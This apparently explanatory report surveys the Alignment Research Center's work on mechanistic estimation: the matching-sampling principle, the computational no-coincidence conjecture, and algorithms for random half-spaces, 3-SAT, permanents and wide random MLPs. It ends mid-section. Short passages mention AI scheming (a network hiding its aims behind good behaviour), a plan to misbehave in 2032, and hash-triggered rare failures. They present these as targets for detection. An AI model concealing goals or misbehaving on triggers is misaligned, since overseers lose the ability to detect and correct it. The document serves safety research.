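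Eric Neyman and his colleagues proposed the principle in November 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Until then, the Center had no benchmark for when a mechanistic estimate was good enough. It had tried to define good explanations by criteria such as bits of surprise, but Hilton says it was never clear why an explanation needed to meet them. Under the new principle, a better explanation is one that allows a more accurate estimate.

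### The conditions

Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, combined with the catastrophe detector so that it outputs a single number. The input x is a string of n random bits. This covers realistic inputs, because the first part of M_θ can be a generator that turns random bits into pictures or text. The task is to estimate the average output, E[M_θ(x)].

The estimator G is an algorithm that receives the weights θ, the advice π and a tolerance ε. In the first version of the principle, every architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections, without particular weights) has an estimator G that works for all possible weights. For any weights θ there is some advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that three conditions hold for every ε:

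1. G takes at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) · Time(M_θ), which is the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the mean squared error of sampling with N = 1/ε² runs. For a failure rate p, this is p(1 − p)/N, as before. With ε = 0.01, G can therefore take about as long as 10,000 random runs and must be at least as accurate as sampling with that many runs.

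People don't have to be able to understand the advice, and the Alignment Research Center expects that it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. This is clearly different from most interpretability research. The limit on the advice's length reflects a belief that the amount of structure in an object can't be much larger than the object itself.

### Why the first version fails

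The average output is one number, so the advice could contain it and G could copy it. This would satisfy the conditions on time and error without explaining anything about the network.

Neyman and his colleagues fix this by giving the network a second input c, called the context. For a chatbot, c might be the developer's instructions and x the user's message. The advice has to be fixed first, and only then does one choose c at random. G now has to estimate the average output for that context, and the error condition becomes

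E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A 100-bit context has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, each with its own average. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a table of all these averages would exceed the advice's length limit, so the advice has to contain something more general.

The condition covers only the average error over contexts. Requiring accuracy in every context would be too strict, because the context c could be a program that the network runs, and advice written beforehand can't describe every possible program.

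### Finding the advice during training

The second version says that good advice exists, but it would be of little use if nobody could find it. A third version, called "train and explain", therefore includes an algorithm for finding it. Training starts from a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training examples. The training algorithm T turns this seed into the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the advice E(s), taking at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes. The error condition now averages over seeds as well:

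E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it forms, instead of searching for it in the finished weights. If E took as long as T, it would double the compute needed for training. The Alignment Research Center considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

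### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition the principle would be trivial, because random sampling meets the other two on average. The conjecture's content therefore depends entirely on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition.

A mechanistic estimate may not rely on the assumption that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer applies this rule to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. For example, an estimate may not assume that two neurons are usually active together just because they were in 100 random runs.

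The Alignment Research Center gives a variant of Wu's example, in which a program outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. If mean propagation suggests an average output of 0, and there is no other information about the structure, a mechanistic estimator must return

100/2ⁿ,

while sampling would return 1. If the network really does output 1 on every input, the Center believes that some short piece of advice explains why, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving it.

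In that example sampling does better until the advice arrives. Winer has an example where the mechanistic estimate should be better from the start. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, after calculating it for only m of them:

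- Sampling adds up the m values and divides by m.
- The mechanistic estimator adds up the same m values and divides by 2³⁰.

The mechanistic estimator assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values for different numbers are unrelated, so it estimates zero for every number it hasn't checked. With m = 1,000, sampling has a typical error of about 0.03. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly a thousand times more accurate.

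Nobody has proved that the values are unrelated in this way. Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly if they are related, but argues that some piece of advice would then describe the relationship and correct the estimate. He also notes that the estimator may choose its m numbers at random. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to decide what to examine, but not to draw conclusions about what it hasn't examined.

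Winer also describes a mechanistic analysis as one that breaks a network into pieces that can't conspire. No single neuron can deceive anyone, but many neurons interacting could, so the pieces must be independent of each other as well as individually harmless.

Hilton says the Center's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, with very few edge cases, but he accepts that outsiders can't yet check these judgements against a definition. Researchers can prove that a particular estimator matches sampling, and people may agree that it is mechanistic, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

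### The case for the principle

The Alignment Research Center first shows how much an estimator can gain from structure, with a case like the detector that depends on 20 features. Here the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each for one input in a million, so the failure rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one failure. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

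Three million runs would give only a rough estimate, since each condition would occur about once. Measuring each frequency to within 10% would take about 300 million runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸. The calculation is only partly mechanistic, because it finds the three frequencies by sampling. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist's account, compares this kind of reasoning to the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for nuclear power plants and aircraft.

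This example shows that structure can help, but the principle is the stronger claim that a mechanistic estimator never has to do worse than sampling. The Center's argument starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits. Mean propagation estimates that the circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would usually reveal the difference. If the outputs were 2¹⁰⁰ independent coin tosses, their average would almost certainly be within 10⁻¹⁴ of one half, so some structure must account for the gap.

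One possibility is that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs. Consider the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), which outputs TRUE only when all three bits are TRUE. Mean propagation treats the two brackets as independent and estimates the probability of TRUE as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. If the advice lists such repetitions, the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

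Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, which leaves 1,024 different cases. The circuit might output 1 on 49% of them by chance. There would be no further explanation for the 49%, but the advice can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then run all 1,024 cases and get the exact average, while 10,000 random runs would typically be off by half a percentage point.

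If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and assume that the rest average one half. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. The gain is modest, which is why the principle is only that analysis can match sampling. When an average depends on many effectively random results, there may be no way to estimate it much better than by calculating some of them.

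Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture require a mechanistic estimator to outperform every sampling method, including importance sampling. An importance sampler is itself a program that turns random bits into a number whose average is the failure rate. Applying the principle to this program instead of the network implies that some mechanistic estimate should do as well as the sampler.

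### From matching sampling to beating it

Matching random sampling would not be enough for rare failures, since sampling can't measure them either. The Alignment Research Center expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks. Sampling error depends only on the output's variance and the number of runs, so sampling gains nothing from a network's structure. Sampling should therefore be hardest to match on networks without structure. A mechanistic estimator that matches it even on those should have an advantage on trained networks, because training creates a lot of structure.

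This expectation is plausible, but the conditions don't guarantee it. An estimator could meet them for every network without ever doing much better than sampling. For example, using a trained network's structure might take enough computation to cancel the advantage.

A more basic problem is that an estimate of zero already matches sampling when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the estimate of zero has a squared error of p², while sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N, which is larger whenever N is below 1/p. For a failure rate of one in a billion and 10,000 runs, the error is 10⁻¹⁸ for zero and about 10⁻¹³ for sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a "lazy estimator" that always guesses zero. The error condition is therefore easy to meet for the failures that sampling can't measure.

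The principle is harder to satisfy when the comparison is with an importance sampler. If the sampler measures p to within 10%, the mechanistic estimate must do the same, so an estimate of zero would fail. But this helps only when someone already has a good sampler. Nobody knows of one for the model that misbehaves when the first 30 bits of a hash are zero, so an estimate of zero would do as well as any known method limited to 65,536 runs. A useful estimate would have to do better than the principle requires, for instance by recognising the hash function.

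The Center has met the conditions in some simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental success for wide networks with random weights. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers.

### Do surprising facts always have a reason?

The principle assumes that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason short enough to write down. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* traces this idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that there is a reason for every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. For example, mathematicians believe, without a proof, that every digit is equally common in the decimal expansion of π. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find an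 explanation.

Neyman turned this informal idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random function, the output for each of them ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that this never happens is about

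(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and one would expect about 1,000 of them to give an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit can still have this property for a reason. For example, if it flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture claims that there is a fast algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit and a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the circuit's size, and the same limit applies to the length of the advice. The verifier must satisfy two requirements:

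- For every circuit with the property P, there is some advice that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no such advice.

An earlier draft of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. With property P, only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is likely to be an exception, so for large n a few random runs would almost certainly miss it. A developer who wants to rule out a rare failure faces the same difficulty.

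The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible pattern. On average, one of the 2ⁿ relevant settings of those 2n bits should lead to an output ending in n zeros, and the chance that none do is 1/e, or about 37%. The verifier has to accept all such circuits that have the property, and will probably accept some that don't. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement about short proofs that most complexity theorists believe is false.

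The conjecture also depends on what counts as an outrageous coincidence, since among enough possibilities some unlikely ones will occur. Hilton suggests accounting for the number of bits needed to specify the possibility. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true without any special reason.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a proof that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This could also count against the conjecture, because anyone who accepts the assumption but finds one of the stronger versions implausible has to reject the original too.

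### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, try to replace the circuits with neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, because otherwise a property that holds for every input may not be surprising.

They show that very wide and deep random networks behave this way exactly when the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, satisfies

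E[σ(z)] = 0, with z drawn from a standard Gaussian.

(A function that merely multiplies its input by a constant doesn't count.) The result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. To see where the condition comes from, take two inputs and let k be the correlation between the values they produce at one layer. At the next layer, the correlation is

E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

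where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k. For two unrelated inputs, k = 0 and the formula becomes E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²]. ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer. After two layers it is 0.49, and it continues to rise towards 1, which means that a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input. With tanh, an S-shaped function whose average is zero, the correlation shrinks towards 0 instead. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU has the same effect.

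Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, each either −1 or 1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes every output negative. As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, but the verifier may accept at most 1%. Considering only half of the outputs would avoid this problem.

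Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They also point out that the outputs of random reversible circuits are much closer to independent than they can prove the outputs of neural networks to be, and that neural networks might need to be exponentially wide to come as close to independence.

They argue that the original conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. The Alignment Research Center has said that a refutation might cause it to lose faith in explaining neural networks and change its research direction. But both versions of the conjecture are about typical random systems, while a trained network results from a long search for good performance. A refutation would therefore weaken the main reason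 to expect that explanations exist, but it would not show that trained networks lack them.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that some behaviour may have no explanation that an algorithm could use. The Center replies that the advice only has to cover structure, and the estimator can treat everything else as random. It would handle the structureless noise that made compact proofs so loose in the same way. However, Winer admits that his colleagues don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires them to identify and use structure. He says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

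Winer's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression, since anything with structure has a shorter description. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. Running that program would take as long as the original training, so he suggests that the advice might also include longer programs that run faster.

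Another objection is that the estimator can't check whether the advice is true. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights, and each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings gives an unrelated random function on about a million inputs. A typical function outputs 1 on 50% of the inputs, to within about 0.05 percentage points, but the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions outputs 1 on about 51.8%. If someone selects that function, 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference, while a mechanistic estimator that treats it as an ordinary random function would stay very close to 50%. Because the function has no structure for the advice to describe, the advice has to state that the function is unusual, without a way for the estimator to check it.

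The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable. In the "train and explain" version, the advice comes from an algorithm that has followed the training, so the advice can record that training searched through many candidates and picked an extreme one. The alternative is to multiply the estimator's time by the length of the weights. In the example, this would allow 10 million runs instead of 10,000, enough to check every input. For a network with billions of weights, it would take far too much computation, and the Center doubts it would be feasible.

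The guarantee is also weaker than a proof about one network, because the error condition averages over random seeds. PAC-Bayes theorems have the same limitation.

Finally, advice may exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently recover its structure from the finished code. Winer gives this as the reason to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights. But "train and explain" is a conjecture that every training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, and nobody has a general method for constructing one. The Alignment Research Center says it is unclear whether a process that tracks training would have enough time to find the network's compressed description.

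## Why begin with random and very small models?

The Alignment Research Center has tested the matching sampling principle mostly on neural networks with random weights, which nobody deploys, and on even simpler problems. Its researchers hope to learn from these cases how a good mechanistic estimator works before they have to deal with what training adds.

### From language models to theory

In the experiments on small transformers, importance sampling had beaten the activation methods, but Hilton's group still had theoretical reasons to think that methods using the network's internals should eventually do better. The experiments revealed little about how to build a better method of this kind, or how accurate the best one could be for the same compute. The group's response, which Hilton describes as going back to basics, was to take networks simpler than a one-layer transformer, look for the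 best possible algorithm, and prove how well it performs.

Random weights give researchers a well-defined and feasible question to study: how accurately can an algorithm calculate a network's average output in a given time? A simple random network has no structure to point out, so the algorithm needs no advice about it. Researchers can draw as many new random networks as they like and compare the algorithm's average error with the error of sampling, which they know from a formula.

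The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds that random problems are often easy enough to solve but hard enough to require new methods. They are also easy to divide among researchers. Winer, also of the Center, suggests giving each kind of network to academics who already know the relevant mathematics, and says that each new kind still teaches his colleagues something.

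### The base case of an induction

Every network has random weights before its first training step. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* therefore compares the research plan to a proof by induction. Induction proves a statement for all whole numbers by proving it for the first (the base case) and showing that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next (the inductive step). In the research plan, the base case is an accurate estimate for the random network, and the inductive step would update the estimator's advice with each training step.

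The Center expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case, which is estimation for networks with random weights. Success in the base case alone establishes nothing about later steps, but the induction can't start without it.

The argument for very small trained networks is different because, unlike random ones, they contain structure. A method that can't explain a network with a few hundred parameters is unlikely to explain one with billions, and researchers have a better chance of seeing where the method went wrong in a small network. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, the Center published a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters because it thinks researchers put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding very large ones.

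Failure on a small network is not always conclusive, however. Some approximations improve with size, including the one in the Center's first solved problem.

### Random half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, a vector v defines the half-space of all points x with v·x ≥ 0. Given k random vectors v₁, … , vₖ of length 1 in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability that a random point x lies in all k half-spaces. This is the probability that every neuron is active in a single layer of k ReLU neurons with these weights.

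If the vectors were all at right angles to each other, the probability would be exactly 2⁻ᵏ. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, and their dot products are typically about 1/√n. The difficult part is correcting 2⁻ᵏ for these small dot products.

Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The product h₁(x)h₂(x)…hₖ(x) is 1 only if x lies in all of them, so its average is the answer. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the algorithm approximates this product with a polynomial, adding one half-space at a time:

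1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next hₜ.
3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest mean squared difference from it.
4. After all k half-spaces, report the exact average of the final polynomial.

This is a deduction-projection estimator, with step 2 as the deduction and step 3 as the projection. For d = 1, one can do the whole calculation by hand. The polynomial then has the form a + b·x, where a is a number and b is a vector. We can take x to be a standard Gaussian, since only its direction matters. Steps 2 and 3 turn a and b into

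a′ = a/2 + (b·v)/√(2π) and b′ = b/2 + av/√(2π).

Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the first half-space gives a = 1/2 and b = v₁/√(2π). The second gives

a = 1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ = v₁·v₂.

The exact probability for two half-spaces is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If ρ = 0.1, the linear estimate is 0.26592 and the true value is 0.26594. Random sampling would need about 275 million runs to be as accurate.

With four half-spaces, the linear version begins to lose information. The true probability contains the terms ρ₁₂ρ₃₄, ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ and ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ with equal weight, where ρᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, but the linear version includes only the first. To include the other two, the polynomial would have to keep the quadratic term (v₁·x)(v₂·x) until the third and fourth half-spaces are added.

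Even so, the linear version can estimate very small probabilities. A random point lies in all of 30 random half-spaces about once in a billion draws. In 10,000 dimensions, the simple guess of 2⁻³⁰ is typically off by about 13%. The linear version reduces this error to about 1%, using roughly as much arithmetic as two runs of the network. Random sampling would need about ten trillion runs to be as accurate.

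### Choosing the degree

A higher degree gives a better approximation but takes longer. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has about nᵈ coefficients, ignoring constant factors. To compete with sampling that uses 1/ε² runs, the algorithm should have at most about one coefficient per run. It therefore uses the largest d for which

nᵈ ≤ 1/ε².

This degree is also high enough for the required accuracy. Partway through the half-spaces, the full product is f × g, where g is the part the algorithm has already multiplied out and f is the part still to come. The algorithm only needs to preserve the average of f × g. The vectors in f, which it has not used yet, are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average f's mean square within each degree is spread evenly over the independent polynomials of that degree. Since f is always 0 or 1, its mean square is at most 1, and each of the roughly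 nᵈ⁺¹ independent polynomials of degree d + 1 gets at most about 1/nᵈ⁺¹. Dropping them all therefore causes a mean squared error of about 1/nᵈ⁺¹, which is below ε² because d + 1 was too large to satisfy the condition.

For example, with n = 100 and 10,000 runs, the rule gives d = 2. The mean squared error is then around one in a million, ignoring constant factors, compared with around one in 10,000 for sampling.

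The remaining difficulty is speed. The obvious way to find the best polynomial is linear regression, which takes about 1/ε⁴ operations per half-space. In the same example, that is 100 million operations, while sampling needs only about one million (10,000 dot products of length 100).

The researchers solved this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is a standard Gaussian, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero, so the algorithm can delete high-degree terms without adjusting the others. This would not work with ordinary powers, because z³ is correlated with z, and deleting z³ would change the best coefficient for z. Each half-space also depends on x only through v·x, so multiplying by it mixes terms along only one direction.

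The resulting algorithm takes time proportional to k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. It is faster in high dimensions unless ε is extremely small. Hilton reports a proof that its error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's, and an experiment in which it shrank slightly faster. The experiment counted one polynomial term as one random run, although a term takes more computation, so it is better evidence for the trend than for the size of the advantage.

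At k = 30, the linear version is more accurate than the matching sampling principle requires, because with 10,000 runs even an estimate of zero beats sampling for more than about 13 half-spaces.

### Satisfiability and permanents

The same approach applies to other products of random functions. At each stage, the estimator keeps the information about g that is likely to matter most when the remaining factors are multiplied in. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic L² sketching. For half-spaces, this means keeping the low-degree polynomials. For other problems, researchers have to work out what to keep, and they have managed this mostly when the random functions are simple and highly symmetric.

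One such problem is random 3-SAT. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇" is false for one in eight settings of its variables, and the task is to estimate the fraction of settings that satisfy all k random clauses. If the clauses were independent, this fraction would be (7/8)ᵏ, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses. But clauses that share a variable are related. If one contains x₁ and another contains "not x₁", they can't both be false, so the probability that both are true is 0.75 instead of the 0.766 expected if they were independent. The Center has two algorithms that account for such relationships and match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

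Winer's algorithm for 3-SAT also works for some functions that are only partly random. It represents each function as a weighted sum of products of the input bits, and the weights can have any size as long as their signs are random.

Results for permanents are mixed. The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is the sum of n! products, each found by choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them. If every entry is 1 or −1 at random, it is trivial to match sampling's accuracy. The products are uncorrelated and average zero, so estimating their mean as zero gives a mean squared error of 1/n!. For a 20 × 20 table, sampling would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ runs to do as well.

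If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are related, because two products that share an entry are both zero whenever that entry is zero. The permanent then counts, for instance, the ways to assign n workers to n jobs they are qualified for. The Center's method is still clearly worse than sampling here.

Some versions of the half-space problem also remain open. The Center believes, "modulo some details", that it can handle vectors drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, which allows them to cluster around one direction. It has no general solution for other covariances or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm, and it doesn't know whether the learned case would require advice.

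### Do the lessons transfer?

The main objection to this strategy is that dangerous behaviour comes from training. A random network contains nothing like a plan to misbehave in 2032, so an estimator could work perfectly on random networks and still be unable to detect such a plan in a trained one.

Half-spaces show how a method can fail once the weights are no longer random. Suppose training has made all 30 vectors in 10,000 dimensions identical. A random point then lies in all the half-spaces with probability 50%, but the linear version estimates about 2%. With a budget of 10,000 runs, the rule for choosing the degree gives d = 1, so the algorithm would use this estimate. Sampling with the same budget would be accurate to within about half a percentage point.

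Random problems also avoid the plan's most uncertain assumption, which is that finding a good explanation for everything a network computes is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, gives this less than even odds, although he thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. Simple random networks need no explanation, so success with them is almost no evidence that explanations are easy enough to find.

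A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related doubt about scheming, in which a network hides its aims behind good behaviour. An explanation of limited size would have to include the scheming, even though scheming doesn't improve the network's performance or make it simpler to describe. The explanation would also have to leave out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. Random networks can't show whether any method would choose the right details.

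The Center replies that a trained network might be treated as a random instance of a more complicated family. In the example with 30 identical vectors, the weights are extremely unusual for 30 independent random directions, but typical of a distribution whose mean is the shared direction and whose spread is close to zero. If the advice supplied that distribution, an estimator for the clustered case could use it. Winer describes the general aim as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. On this view, the estimators developed for random families would still be useful after training, and the advice would specify which family to use.

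This is a reasonable hope, but much is still missing. The Alignment Research Center can handle only a narrow range of distributions in the half-space problem, and it presents the general idea as speculative. Random weights also don't always mean a lack of structure. The Center expects interesting structure to arise even in random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly and can in principle carry out any computation. It thinks that solving these networks could be major progress towards the general principle.

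### What would count against the strategy

Christiano describes a "bold conjecture" that for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional compute than the best empirical method. A simple family of random problems on which mechanistic estimates persistently fell behind would be evidence against it. Permanents of matrices with entries of 0 and 1 are a candidate, though nobody has shown that a better mechanistic estimator is impossible.

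The objection about transfer needs a different test. Random instances would prove a poor starting point if estimators for random half-spaces didn't help with learned ones, or if each small trained network needed a new method invented by hand. A reply on the Center's behalf in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* says that the Center can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining those in AlgZoo would be "a huge milestone". It adds that the Center is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

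Time is limited as well. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

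## What has been shown for wide random networks?

For a wide enough neural network with random weights, an algorithm can estimate the average output more accurately than sampling with the same amount of computation, without running the network on any inputs. Wilson Wu and five colleagues at the Alignment Research Center proved a version of this result and tested it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026. Their algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation by also tracking how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. Its advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In a public contest on networks with 32 layers, the best methods were mostly forms of sampling.

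### The estimation problem

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The networks here have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each:

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽²⁾ φ(W⁽¹⁾x)) … ).

Each W is an n × n table of weights, and φ is the activation function, which is ReLU in most of the experiments. Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussians.

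The algorithm receives one particular set of weights and must estimate the average of each output over all inputs. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, so it describes a whole family of networks rather than any one member.

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers, the total time is proportional to n²/ε².

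With one hidden layer, we can calculate the average exactly. The input to hidden neuron j is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a standard deviation sⱼ equal to the root of the sum of its squared weights. Its ReLU output averages 0.399sⱼ, so output i averages

Σⱼ W⁽²⁾ᵢⱼ × 0.399sⱼ.

This takes about as much arithmetic as a few runs of the network. Neurons in a second hidden layer receive weighted sums of ReLU outputs, and these sums are only approximately Gaussian. The rest of the algorithm accounts for their deviation from a Gaussian.

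### Cumulants

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian if none of them dominates. For example, the output of a ReLU with a Gaussian input centred on zero has a skewness of 1.64, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. If 256 such outputs are independent, a random weighted sum of them has a typical skewness of only about 0.025.

Cumulants measure what remains. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. For quantities with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is

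κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ],

and the fourth-order cumulant subtracts whatever the covariances already explain:

κ(W, X, Y, Z) = E[WXYZ] − E[WX]E[YZ] − E[WY]E[XZ] − E[WZ]E[XY].

If all four are the same standard Gaussian, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution.

In a wide random network, higher-order cumulants are smaller. The mean square of an order-r cumulant of the inputs to a layer's neurons is typically about 1/nʳ⁻¹. It is larger, about 1/nʳ⁻², if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, as in a variance. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order K. It starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. It then returns the first-order cumulants of the outputs, which are the estimated averages.

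### Through the weights

Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. If Z = WX, then

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀ κ(Xₐ, Xᵦ, X꜀),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. There is no approximation in this step, but it is expensive. There are n³ third-order cumulants, and each is a sum of n³ terms. Applying the matrix to one index at a time reduces the work from n⁶ operations to about 3n⁴. For order K, the cost is proportional to nᴷ⁺¹.

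### Through the activation function

The activation step uses the Hermite polynomials that also appear in the half-space problem. If z is a standard Gaussian, then

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The Hermite coefficient φ̂ₖ is k! times the number in front of the polynomial of degree k, so ReLU's first five coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. The algorithm calculates separate coefficients for each neuron from the mean and variance of its input. The coefficients therefore already include the full effect of the mean and variance, and the higher cumulants only supply corrections. The average output of a neuron, for example, is

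E[φ(Z)] = φ̂₀ + φ̂₃κ₃/6 + φ̂₄κ₄/24 + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of its input. Suppose the input has mean 1, variance 1 and κ₃ = 0.1. A Gaussian with this mean and variance would give an average ReLU output of 1.083, and the third-order correction is −0.242 × 0.1/6, or about −0.004.

The relationships between neurons have similar formulas. For two ReLU neurons whose inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of the outputs is

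0.25c + 0.08c² + …

In a network of width 256, c is typically about 1/16, so keeping only the first term causes an error of about 2%.

Activation functions also create new higher-order cumulants. For three ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs and pairwise covariances c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃, the third-order cumulant of the outputs is approximately

0.1(c₁₂c₂₃ + c₁₂c₁₃ + c₁₃c₂₃).

The inputs have no third-order cumulants, but the outputs do. Each covariance is about 1/√n, so these new cumulants are about 1/n. A general formula expresses every output cumulant as a sum, with one term for each way of linking the neurons through their input cumulants. The algorithm keeps the terms that matter most in wide networks.

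### Two necessary adjustments

The approximation is inaccurate when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. The variance of a ReLU output is its covariance with itself, so c = 1 and the first term gives 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. Making the network wider does not reduce this error.

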